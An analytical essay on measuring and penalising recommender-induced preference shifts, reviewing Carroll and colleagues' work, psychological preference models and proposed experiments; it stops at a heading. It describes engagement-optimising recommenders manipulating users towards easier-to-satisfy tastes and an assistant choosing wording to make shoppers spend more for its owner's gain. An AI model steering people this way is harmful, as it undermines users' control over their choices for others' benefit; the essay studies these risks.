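A developer can ask a rater the same question twice, but a recommender usually has only a log of what it showed people and what they clicked. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to learn from such a log how recommendations change people's preferences, and then to penalise a new recommender for causing unwanted changes. Earlier researchers had written the rules of preference change by hand instead of learning them from data.

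They were concerned about platforms that use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward over many steps. If the reward is engagement, the system can increase it by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, for instance because the platform has more content that matches them.

### From clicks to a penalty

The method represents a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, u(t), and each item as another list, x. She values an item at u(t)·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. At each step she picks one item from a slate, the set of items on her screen. How her preferences then change depends on the slate and on the rest of her internal state, such as her beliefs.

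Carroll and colleagues have to assume a choice model, the rule that turns preferences into choice probabilities. They use a version of the conditional logit:

P(choose x) is proportional to (share of x in the slate) × exp(β u·x).

The number β sets how closely choices follow preferences. At zero, the user picks at random from the slate, and as β grows she picks the most valued item more and more reliably. For two equally common items A and B, the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, and the chance of choosing A is

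logistic(β × (value of A − value of B)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

They argue that this assumption is almost necessary. Known algorithms can learn a hidden state and its link to behaviour together, but only if the state has a known number of dimensions and changes linearly, and neither is likely to be true of people.

A neural network then takes each user's past slates and choices and produces a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step. The choice model uses this distribution and the next slate to predict clicks. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the clicks in the log, without any measurement of the users' preferences.

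To forecast the effect of a new recommender, Carroll's team feed a user's history into their model and let the new recommender choose a slate. They draw a click from the predicted probabilities, add the slate and the click to the history, and repeat. They also use a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from her later clicks, and a third to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

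The penalty compares her preferences with two baselines. One is her initial preferences, u(0). The other is the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that showed random slates, which Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts. Write r(u) for the value of the items she chose, judged by preferences u. The penalised objective at each step is

r(u(t)) − a × [r(u(t)) − r(u(0))] − b × [r(u(t)) − r(u(random))],

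and collecting terms gives

(1 − a − b) × r(u(t)) + a × r(u(0)) + b × r(u(random)).

The experiments used a = b = 1/3, which gives all three terms the same weight. A recommender scores well if its items suit the user's current preferences, her earlier preferences and the preferences she would otherwise have had.

### The simulated test

Nobody can observe real users' preferences to check the estimates, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users. They placed preferences and items on a circle and set an item's value to the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preferences. The rules for how preferences change come from a theory by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues (2021), in which people partly choose what to prefer. A simulated user expects future slates to resemble the current one and tends to move towards preferences that such slates would satisfy, but still gives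 90 per cent of the weight to her present preferences.

The researchers also gave the recommender an incentive to manipulate users. All users started with preferences at around 130 degrees. Those whose preferences lay near 270 degrees chose with β = 4, and those near 80 degrees with β = 1. If half a slate matches a user's preference exactly and the other half lies at a right angle to it, the user picks a matching item 98 per cent of the time when β is 4 and 73 per cent when it is 1. Users near 270 degrees therefore produce more engagement.

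The data consisted of 10,000 ten-step trajectories, and 7,500 of them were used for training. The next table gives the results when the recommenders could train directly on the simulated users and the researchers knew the true rules of preference change. The one-step recommenders account for only the next choice, while the long-run ones use reinforcement learning over the whole interaction.

| Recommender | Value by present preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random slates | Sum |
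|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised its summed score from 6.33 to 16.05. But the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum, so the higher score shows that the optimisation worked. It is evidence of better treatment of users only if one already accepts the two baselines.

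In practice a developer would have to rely on the learned model both to train the recommender and to evaluate it. Recommenders trained with the learned model had true sums of 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The model's estimates were 7.17 and 15.15, which are in the right order but understate the gap by about a third. The estimates were least accurate for the recommenders that changed people most. For the unpenalised long-run recommender in the table, the model estimated the value by preferences under random slates at 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. A developer would have concluded that users shown random slates would have mildly liked these items, when they would have disliked them.

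The training data were also easier to learn from than a real log. Carroll and colleagues describe half of the data as goal-directed, but according to their appendix, fixed random rules generated the slates in both halves, regardless of what the user had clicked. The data therefore couldn't contain the false influence that can arise on most real platforms when a service recommends more of what people already like.

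### The wrong choice model and the missing cue

Carroll's team tested the effect of a wrong choice model by giving the network a false account of how β varies around the circle. The network's estimates of preferences stayed close to those of a method that knew the true dynamics. Larger errors in β worsened both these estimates and the network's predictions of clicks. Since developers can observe clicks, Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing candidate choice models by how well they predict clicks that the network has not seen.

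This test changed the amount of noise in people's choices but not the form of the model, so clicks still depended only on a latent preference, the make-up of the slate and chance. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limitation in their discussion. They use "preferences" to mean "a latent for instantaneous behavior", a notion that is poorly suited to long-term preferences and assumes that fixed preferences exist.

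To see what this could mean in practice, replace the simulated user with a woman who has no standing preference between a thriller and a comedy. She decides by whatever the screen brings to mind. A row of prize-winning comedies at the top pushes her towards the comedy, and a row of thrillers that her friends have watched pushes her towards the thriller. Let c be the strength of this cue, and let

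P(choose the thriller) = logistic(u + c), with u = 0.

Over ten steps, a recommender replaces the comedy row with the thriller row, which moves c from −1 to +1. Her rate of choosing the thriller rises from logistic(−1) = 27 per cent to logistic(1) = 73 per cent. An analyst whose model omits c will attribute this change to u and conclude that u rose from −1 to +1, although it was zero throughout.

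The mistake also affects the penalty. If the thriller has a value of u/2 and the comedy −u/2, they differ by u. Her choices on the last screen are then worth 0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.23 by the preferences that the analyst attributes to her at the end, and −0.23 by those he attributes to her at the start. The recommender therefore incurs a penalty of 0.46 (before weighting) for that one step. It could have avoided this by leaving the comedy row in place permanently, which would have looked like respect for her love of comedies.

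The opposite error is more worrying. Suppose she really acquires a taste for thrillers, so that u rises from 0 to 2, while the cue falls from +1 to −1. The sum u + c stays at 1 and she chooses the thriller 73 per cent of the time throughout, so the analyst sees no shift and the penalty is zero.

A model can make either mistake and still predict well. A woman with u = 0 and c = 1 behaves like a woman with u = 1 and no cue, so a model that confuses them loses no accuracy on clicks from the same log. Because the cue changes slowly, her recent clicks indicate its current value, and the network can predict the next click well by changing its estimate of u instead. Carroll and colleagues note in an appendix that several distributions of preferences may produce the same choices, so the correct one may be unidentifiable. They didn't find this to be a problem in their experiments, where the shape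 they assumed for the distributions was enough to recover good estimates. But their simulated users had real preferences and no cues, and both assumptions are in doubt here.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the old cue returns. If the service puts the comedy row back, the analyst's model still predicts that she will choose the thriller 73 per cent of the time, but she will choose it 27 per cent of the time. Unfortunately, the method is meant to judge a recommender before deployment. Adding the cue, c, to the model helps only if the log recorded it and it varied independently of both time and the user. The wordings in the earlier health app did not vary in this way.

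### Stronger preferences or steadier choices

Even without cues, a stronger preference and less noise can produce the same choice probabilities in the model. In the logit, the random part of each judgment has a spread proportional to 1/β, and the chance of choosing the thriller depends only on the product βu. If β = 1 and u = 1, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time. If this later rises to logistic(2) = 88 per cent, her preference may have doubled (β = 1, u = 2) or the noise may have halved (β = 2, u = 1).

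Asking her again doesn't help, because in both cases two independent answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21 per cent of the time. A model that holds β fixed will always attribute the change to preferences, even if all that changed is that the service replaced blurred thumbnails with clear ones, or that she no longer browses on a crowded train.

Her other choices can help distinguish a stronger taste for thrillers from a drop in noise. Suppose she used to choose a drama over a documentary 60 per cent of the time. If only her taste for thrillers has grown, this figure should stay at 60. If the noise has halved in all her choices, it should rise to 69. The comparison fails if all her preferences have strengthened in the same proportion, because that is mathematically identical to a drop in noise.

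Carroll and colleagues supplied β for every point on the circle in their simulation, so they settled the question by assumption. The question would matter a good deal on a real platform, because the recommender in their example had an incentive to make users more predictable. A user who becomes easier to predict could have been manipulated into a narrower taste, or could have learned how the service works.

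### Random slates as a baseline

Carroll and colleagues define a person's natural preferences as those she would develop with access to all content, the ability to process it and full control over how her preferences changed. Nobody can collect data on a person in these ideal conditions, so they substitute random slates of content, which at least remove the recommender's control over what people see.

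A random recommender is still an elicitation procedure, because it presents certain options in a certain layout and records which one the user picks. For the woman who decides by the row at the top of the screen, the result depends on what the designers of the random version put there. If they keep the comedy row as a fixed part of the page, she chooses the thriller 27 per cent of the time. If they remove both rows and nothing else sways her, she chooses it half the time, but that rate describes her behaviour on a plain page and is no more her true preference than the 27 per cent was.

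Random cues also change how strong a preference looks. Suppose another user does prefer the thriller, with u = 1, and each random page carries a cue of +2 or −2 with equal probability. She chooses the thriller 95 per cent of the time when the cue is +2 and 27 per cent when it is −2, or 61 per cent overall. A model that omits cues gives an estimate of u = 0.45 from that overall rate. If she then moves to a recommender with plain pages, she chooses the thriller 73 per cent of the time. The model's estimate rises to u = 1, as if the new recommender had more than doubled her preference.

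The choice of what to randomise also matters. If 80 per cent of a catalogue is thrillers, drawing titles at random fills most of the screen with thrillers, while drawing genres at random does not. Carroll and colleagues avoided this question by spreading the simulated content evenly around the circle, but users' preferences still drifted from around 130 degrees towards 80 under their random recommender.

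Random slates are still useful. A random recommender can't adapt to a user's weaknesses, so a comparison with it shows how much difference the adaptation makes. But this only compares two ways of presenting films, and the word "natural" suggests more than that.

### Processes with changing rewards

Two years later, Carroll and colleagues generalized the problem. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step, consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each step. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set of cognitive states for the person, each with its own reward function. The system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another, so the same action may be good by her current standards and bad by her earlier ones.

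They compared eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Standards by which it judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores what she wanted before she was influenced |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Can lock her in or leave her dissatisfied |
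| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Rules out improving on the natural course, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Present ones, if they develop as they would without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and can still favour influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to pick it |
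| ParetoUD | All of them, none of which may prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues place their own 2022 method under natural shifts. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how such an objective can fail. A man named Derek wants to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, after which he would hate the life. Suppose that he values a day of writing at +10 beforehand and −10 afterwards, and that a day without writing is worth zero to him either way. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so both baselines in the 2022 objective value the writing at +10. With equal weights, a day of writing scores

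(−10 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 3.3,

which beats zero. The objective favours pushing him into a life he hates, and the penalty for changing his preferences has turned into a bonus. This happens because the 2022 formula penalises items that his earlier self would have valued less than his present self does. It doesn't measure how far he has moved.

The framework doesn't separate drift from context effects either. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, and influence means any departure from how these states would have developed if the system had done nothing, so the effect of a passing cue on a screen counts as influence. The conspiracy example also counts, even though Bob reverts to his original standards as soon as the recommender stops pushing him. His preferences haven't drifted by the definition used here. A designer may still want to prevent such temporary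 effects, since they can do harm while they last, but a penalty on lasting change would miss them.

In their 2024 analysis, Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions and their dynamics are known. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between objectives is hard even with perfect knowledge. They also say that in practice someone would have to learn the dynamics and decide what belongs to the person's cognitive state and what belongs to the outside world, which is the decision between u and c.

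### Dynamics from psychology and from generative models

The dynamics can be learned from clicks or taken from psychology. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three known psychological effects into equations. Mere exposure makes people like what they see often. Operant conditioning moves them towards content that was better than they expected and away from content that was worse. Hedonic adaptation returns their enjoyment to a baseline over time.

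Their equation for mere exposure is

new preference = old preference + g × (item shown − old preference),

where g is between 0 and 1. Score a thriller as 1 and a comedy as 0, and let a user start at 0.5 with g = 0.1. Ten thrillers in a row take her to 0.83. Under random slates from a catalogue with 80 per cent thrillers, her preference settles around 0.8, and from an evenly split catalogue around 0.5. If this equation is right, the "natural" preferences in Carroll's penalty are largely a copy of the catalogue.

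The experiments behind these equations mostly cover short periods. In one that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra exposure to a product of certain proportions raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the exposure was conspicuous. In another, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. These results show that reactions change with exposure, but provide little evidence about whether the changes last for months. Curmei and colleagues tested their equations only in simulation and say that the models need empirical validation before they are used in a real system. The models also exclude constructed preferences because, as Curmei and colleagues note, they assume that preferences evolve but do not form, so a user already has a preference for content she has never seen.

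Hedonic adaptation leads to a more hopeful prediction than mere exposure. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) uses it to argue that people can return to their original opinions by consuming less of what a system recommends. This return resembles the settled dispositions Kiley and Vaisey found in survey panels, but the panels didn't vary what people saw.

More recent work gives the system a changing state too. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a generative model that learns from its own output. In each round, the model produces candidates, users choose among them according to a logit rule, and the chosen candidates become training data for the next round. Meanwhile, users' preferences move a small step towards the model's average output.

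When the model trained only on selected output, whatever had a large enough initial advantage came to dominate. In an experiment with ten classes of images, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds when users initially preferred them. In a different run, cats came to dominate. When 90 per cent of the training data were real images, all ten classes kept roughly equal shares, whichever class users initially preferred.

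Changing preferences contributed little to the takeover. In the main experiments, preferences moved 1 per cent of the remaining distance in each round, or 18 per cent in total over 20 rounds, and the simulated users preferred aeroplanes from the start. Repeated selection by people with fixed tastes would probably have produced much the same result. Wei and colleagues found that a different rate of adaptation changed how fast preferences drifted but did not prevent the takeover. They also assume that the platform observes preferences exactly, and leave partly observed preferences to later work. They cite experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions, which supports the idea of influence but not this particular equation for it.

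Kanwal and Tran come closest to modeling the constructed user. Their framework builds on the processes with changing rewards, describes elicitation as itself an intervention, and lets both the interaction's design and the system's actions affect how people evaluate things. The framework can therefore include c, but estimating c would still require data in which c and u varied separately.

### The lack of tests on real users

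Nobody appears to have tried the 2022 penalty on real people. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still listed realistic settings with human data as future work. Some researchers now use language models as stand-ins for users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such agents browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films, and then rated 500 randomly selected films. They tended to rate the two genres higher the more they browsed, particularly after 20 pages. *SimUSER* presents this as a replication of the mere exposure effect and calls for further validation. The agents may have been imitating a well-known effect, and their ratings can't show whether the effect lasts in people.

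Curmei and colleagues cite audits of real platforms that did not find the extremism and polarisation that theoretical models predict, which gives some reason to doubt the more dramatic models. Economists have long worked on a related problem. When people repeat a choice, the first one may have changed them or, as in the free-choice experiment, only shown what they already liked. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of choices on Netflix, traces this problem to James Heckman in 1981. Suppose half of a service's viewers pick thrillers over comedies 80 per cent of the time, the other half do so 20 per cent of the time, and no choice affects the next. Viewers who have just picked a thriller will pick another 68 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those who have just picked a comedy. The usual remedy is a model that allows people's preferences to differ in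 many ways and also lets the last choice affect the next. This separates habit from lasting differences between people, but a cue that stays on the screen from one choice to the next could still pass for habit.

An experiment could separate context effects from lasting shifts more directly. A film service could randomly assign half its users to the recommender that moves the cue from −1 to +1, keep the old screen for the rest, and then show everyone the old screen. The group that kept the old screen throughout would choose the thriller 27 per cent of the time. If the other group also returned to 27 per cent, the whole apparent shift of 2 would have been a context effect. If it stayed at 73 per cent, the whole shift would have been lasting. If it fell to 38 per cent, u + c would be −0.5, so a shift of 0.5 would have remained after the thriller row was removed.

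## What a fitted preference trajectory measures

A preference-dynamics model gives each user a number at each moment, and a penalty on shifting preferences depends on how that number moves. Suppose the number for the woman who chooses between thrillers and comedies goes from u = 0 to u = 0.5 and stays there after the old screen returns. Researchers disagree about what has lasted. The number may reflect a stored preference that she reports with error. It may only summarise how often she picks each film in the situations she meets. It may be a by-product of the values, memories and weights from which she builds her answers, or mainly a record of the screens the service showed her.

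### Whether there is a stored preference to recover

The economics tradition assumes that people have preferences before anyone asks about them, as Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) note in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. Achen took a similar view of survey answers. If this view is right, u is a real quantity in the woman's head, and drift is a lasting change in it. A penalty on changes in u would then penalise what its designer intended, provided the designer has modelled the errors correctly.

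Choices alone can't confirm that. In the logit model, a woman with β = 1 and u = 1 picks the thriller 73 per cent of the time. So does a woman with β = −1 and u = −1, who prefers the comedy but tends to pick what she likes less. The second case is implausible, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler models doesn't exclude such cases. The analyst has to exclude them by assumption.

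Many behavioural economists accept that choices depend on context but still assume a stored preference and treat context effects as mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification. In one of their examples, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose fitting prospect theory to the answers, replacing the estimated loss aversion and probability weights with neutral values, and using what remains to choose the treatment. A modeller who estimates u + c from a log and then sets c to zero does much the same.

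Infante and colleagues doubt that what remains is a preference the patient holds. In an experiment they describe, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it, while other students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, but sellers valued the mug at a median of $7.12 and choosers at $3.12. A good reason for the gap is hard to find, but its absence doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Setting loss aversion to neutral favours the lower figure only because the theory already does.

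Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" to steer people towards better choices, look for what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this definition on an imaginary man, Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. His double, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but perfect reasoning and knowledge. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his reasoning doesn't settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, he still feels drawn to the more prominent item, and he can take it without making an error in reasoning. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking, and it would be odd to call that invention Joe's hidden preference.

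Infante and colleagues conclude that purification relies on an "inner rational agent", a reasoner with complete and consistent preferences inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained the psychology of this agent. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. The students who chose a pair of gambles that was $10 worse whatever happened made a similar mistake. But mugs and money have no objective ranking like the one price gives for tariffs.

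The statistician Leonard Savage's choices between gambles show how hard it can be to tell whether someone has corrected a preference or formed a new one. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violate his own axioms of rational choice. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes for 100 numbered tickets, which made it obvious that the options in each pair differed only on the same 11 tickets. This reassured him that his axioms were right, though his first answers still attracted him. The new layout may have helped him see what he really preferred, or it may have led him to form a new preference.

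Defenders of purification reply that it doesn't need an inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman distinguishes his view from the economists', and Infante and colleagues acknowledge in a reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, or whether a person's attitudes are coherent, rather than on how she reasons. This may preserve purified preferences as a standard of welfare, but it helps less with tracking drift, because a student would be consistent whether she valued the mug at $3.12 in both tasks or at $7.12 in both.

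Itamar Simonson defends stored preferences on different grounds. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, he grants that construction often matters, but argues that much of the evidence for it arises because people struggle to judge attributes and trade-offs in absolute terms, so they rely on whatever comparisons are available. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, he also argues that experimenters often choose methods that maximise their chances of finding an effect, at the expense of realism. Research Live's *Why do I like pillows?* gives heavy metal, cucumber sandwiches and facing forwards on a train as examples of the stable preferences he has in mind.

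Simonson thinks that such inherent preferences can lie dormant. A woman who was always disposed to like thrillers, but discovers them at 40, might go from choosing them half the time to 90 per cent of the time. A drift model would count the jump as a shift, and the service that introduced her to the genre would incur a penalty. The discovered preference hypothesis raises the same problem. *Preference construction and preference stability* objects that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear, and that construction can influence both what people expect to enjoy and how much they enjoy it. If so, even her pleasure in her first thriller may depend partly on how the service presented it.

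Hoeffler and Ariely report that most researchers take a middle position, that people construct preferences when they are new to a choice. In one user's trajectory, the answers from the first month might then depend on how the screen presented the options, while those from two years later might express a settled taste. A model with a single u would show her preference changing when she had in fact formed it for the first time.

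### Rates of choice in each context

A planner can judge welfare without assuming a stored preference. Infante and colleagues describe a method by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who separate the objects on offer from "ancillary conditions" that the planner considers irrelevant, such as the position of food on a counter. If someone picks A over B whatever the conditions, the planner treats A as better for her. If her choice depends on the conditions, the planner leaves the comparison open, or first discards choices she made while her attention or reasoning was impaired.

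A student whose two prices for the mug match the medians prefers $9 to the mug and the mug to $2 in both tasks. At $5 she would keep a mug she owned but would take the money if offered a choice between the two, so the method shows no clear preference. The same is true of every sum between $3.12 and $7.12. If her prices a year later are $4 and $8, no comparison has changed from a clear preference for one option to a clear preference for the other, so a cautious analyst would not report a reversal. If they are $8 and $12, she has clearly reversed her preference between the mug and $7.50, from the money to the mug.

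For the film service, the equivalent is to treat the fitted number as a summary of how often the woman picks the thriller in each context. The "latent for instantaneous behavior" in the 2022 recommender model is close to this, as are the settled dispositions that Kiley and Vaisey found in survey panels. Drift is then a lasting change in her rates of choice. The service can detect this if each context occurs often enough both early and late in the log, whether or not she stores any preferences.

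However, she has a separate rate for each context, and one number can't represent them all. Suppose she picks the thriller 40 per cent of the time under a row of comedies and 60 per cent under a row of thrillers, and a year later the figures are 10 and 90. If both rows are equally common, she picks it half the time in both years, and the fitted u stays at zero, even though she has become much easier to steer. Penalising changes in each rate, rather than in the average, would detect this, but it would also penalise a service that taught its users to pay less attention to the top row.

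### The reasons from which people build answers

Query theory is one possible explanation of the rates. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed it to explain why people ask more for something they own than they would pay for it. They propose that people ask themselves a series of questions, such as why they should own a mug and why they shouldn't. People think of more reasons in answer to the first question, partly because those reasons make it harder to think of answers to later ones. Sellers start with the reasons for owning the mug, and buyers start with the reasons against.

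Suppose someone thinks of four reasons in response to the first question she considers and two in response to the second. As a seller, she first considers why she should own the mug, so she thinks of four reasons for owning it and two against. As a buyer, she considers the reasons against first and thinks of four, then only two for, although her memory contains the same reasons in both cases. The sampling model of survey answers also assumes that people use only some of their considerations, but in that model chance plays a larger part in which ones they use.

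Researchers tested the theory by having people list their thoughts while setting a price for a mug. They scored the order of those thoughts from −1, when all the reasons against owning it came first, to 1, when all the reasons for came first. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. This supports the theory only loosely, because buyers also tended to start with reasons for owning the mug. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared when the researchers told people to start with the other question, which is better evidence for the theory.

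Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences derive from values and reasons. They model a decision in three stages: people evaluate the options by separate standards, combine the evaluations where they can, and then decide. Suppose the woman scores the thriller 8 for suspense and 2 for humour, and the comedy 3 and 7. She gives suspense a weight of 0.4 and humour a weight of 0.6, so

thriller = 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4,
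comedy = 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4.

She prefers the comedy. Then she learns from a trailer that the thriller is funnier than she thought and deserves 4 for humour. The thriller's total rises to 5.6, and from then on she prefers it.

The trailer has caused drift if the model counts changes in beliefs as drift, but not if it counts only changes in values and weights. In the first case, a penalty on drift would discourage the service from telling users what its films are like. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 framework includes beliefs and emotions in the cognitive state, while Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences.

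Her choice between these two films can't show whether she learned something new or changed how much weight she gives to suspense. If she had learned nothing and instead raised the weight on suspense from 0.4 to 0.52, the thriller would have gained the same 0.2-point lead. Her other choices could help distinguish the two, because a new weight would improve the score of every suspenseful film relative to the funny ones, while the trailer affects only one film.

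Sometimes people can't combine their evaluations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without being indifferent between them. A model with a single u would probably estimate u at about zero both for this person and for someone who is indifferent. The service could test for the difference by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent should then prefer that option, but someone who can't compare the two may remain undecided.

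### A record of the contexts

If Chater is right that people store no preferences, a model has no stored quantity to estimate, however well it predicts. The fitted number could still summarise how often a user chooses each option, or reflect her memories. More radically, it could mainly reflect the contexts in which the service asked her.

Sunstein and Thaler write that if the arrangement of food in a cafeteria strongly affects what customers take, then customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". They conclude that the cafeteria's director can't simply give customers what they want. Yet their own standard, what customers would choose if they reasoned perfectly, also requires customers to have such preferences. Infante and colleagues point out that Sunstein and Thaler never defend the assumption that these preferences would be independent of context.

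The fitted u can't in general reflect only context, because people differ from one another consistently for years when surveys repeat the same question. But changes in u could still reflect only context. They would then contain no information about drift, and a penalty on them would penalize whoever redesigned the screen. Suppose users' liking for thrillers never changes and has a variance of 4 across users, and a redesign adds 1 to everyone's fitted u. The model will rank the users correctly before and after the redesign, and may predict their clicks well, but all the measured drift will come from the redesign.

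### A test in four parts

A film service could separate many of these possibilities by extending to about six months the experiment in which a random half of its users gradually get the thriller row and the rest keep the comedy row.

The service would first ask everyone some of the same questions twice within a week and again several months later, always on the same test screen. The lag test would then separate noise from slower change.

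Throughout the experiment, on a small share of visits in both groups, a coin toss would also decide which row appeared. These visits would show how each group responds to each row.

At the end, everyone would get the comedy row for a month. If constructed preferences are as short-lived as Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) concluded in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, users should revert to their earlier choices. The month would also show whether any remaining difference was fading.

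Finally, the service would measure preferences in a second way, such as by asking what people would pay for a film, and include films that neither group had seen. If the thriller row had given people a lasting taste for suspense, they should choose new suspenseful films more often and offer more for them.

Randomising the rows matters because a lasting shift in preference and a greater sensitivity to cues can look the same on one screen. Suppose the control group again has u = 0, and the cue is −1 from the comedy row and +1 from the thriller row.

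| Change in the other group | Comedy row | Thriller row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 73% |
| u rises to 0.5 | 38% | 82% |
| Cues become 1.5 times as strong | 18% | 82% |

If each person contributes one choice, the difference between 27 and 38 per cent reaches two standard errors with about 150 people in each group. A shift of 0.1 in u would reach that threshold with about 4,000 people in each group.

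The next table sets out what each account of the fitted number predicts.

| | Stored preference | Rates of choice | Values, memories and weights | Contexts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats on the same screen | Answers move apart if the preference changes | Answers move apart if the rates change | Answers move apart if she learns, forgets or reweighs | Answers vary but don't move apart |
| Randomised rows | One u fits both rows, once the model includes the cue | Each row has its own rate | Rows matter more when they bring different reasons to mind | People who see the same row don't differ consistently |
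| Return of the comedy row | Choices revert unless the preference changed | Choices revert unless the rate for that row changed | Choices revert unless a new memory or weight remains | Choices revert completely |
| Second method | Prices and choices move in the same direction | Prices and choices may move differently | New films with the same qualities are affected too | Prices move only if the pricing screen has a similar cue |
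| What remains unclear | Whether she stores the answer or rebuilds it each time | Which contexts to include in an average | Whether a belief or a value changed, unless the service asks about both | Whether unrecorded contexts explain any remaining differences |

The service should also leave some users in each group unsurveyed until the end, in case the questions themselves change people's preferences.

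### Penalising a redesign and missing a steady push

Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence shows how a penalty can err in both directions. At each step, they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. They limit both the individual distances and their sum. If switching from star ratings to choices shifts the fitted preferences by 0.5 at every step, the distances add up to 10 over 20 steps. If the allowed total is 5, the service can't make the switch, even though it is harmless.

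The jump would cancel out if the designer calculated the baseline with the new format, but not if the baseline came from last year's ratings. Kanwal and Tran can express this difference because they use separate variables for the AI's action and for how it frames options and elicits answers. They also suggest comparing how people would act in a fixed context, but a service would still need to observe people in that context to do so.

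The opposite error occurs when an assistant steers every choice through its wording. Suppose a shopper picks the more expensive of two products 30 per cent of the time under plain wording and 50 per cent under the wording that earns the assistant's owner the most. Over 250 purchases, she buys the more expensive product 50 extra times, and if it costs $2 more, she spends an extra $100. Her preferences haven't drifted, because she returns to 30 per cent when she shops without the assistant, so a penalty on drift is zero.

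A more accurate model would not help. If the assistant introduced its wording halfway through the log, a crude model might count the wording's effect as drift and penalise it by accident. The better a model separates u from c, the more reliably it will attribute no drift to the assistant. If the assistant used the wording from the first day, even the crude model would fit a flat trajectory.

Timing can steer people in the same way. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the time of delivery, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. A food app that earned more from chocolate than from apples could exploit this by asking for orders in the late afternoon.

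Kanwal and Tran's measure can also miss lasting changes, because it compares expected preferences. If a system moves someone's u from 0 to either 2 or −2, with equal probability, the expected value is still 0.

A designer could detect steering that leaves no lasting shift by randomizing the wording for some purchases and comparing what people buy. The effect of wording can't be eliminated, since a product needs some description, just as a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. A more workable rule would forbid the assistant from choosing its wording based on what earns the most.

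Hausman and Welch (2010) give a reason for such a rule. They contrast rational persuasion with "shaping", which uses flaws in people's decision-making to steer them toward an option. In their view, shaping reduces a person's control over her choices even if it benefits her, and this objection holds whether or not the effect lasts. Infante and colleagues respond that Hausman and Welch are again protecting the control of an inner rational agent. Someone who rejects the idea of that agent needs another way to say which influences are improper.

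### Rules for how preferences form

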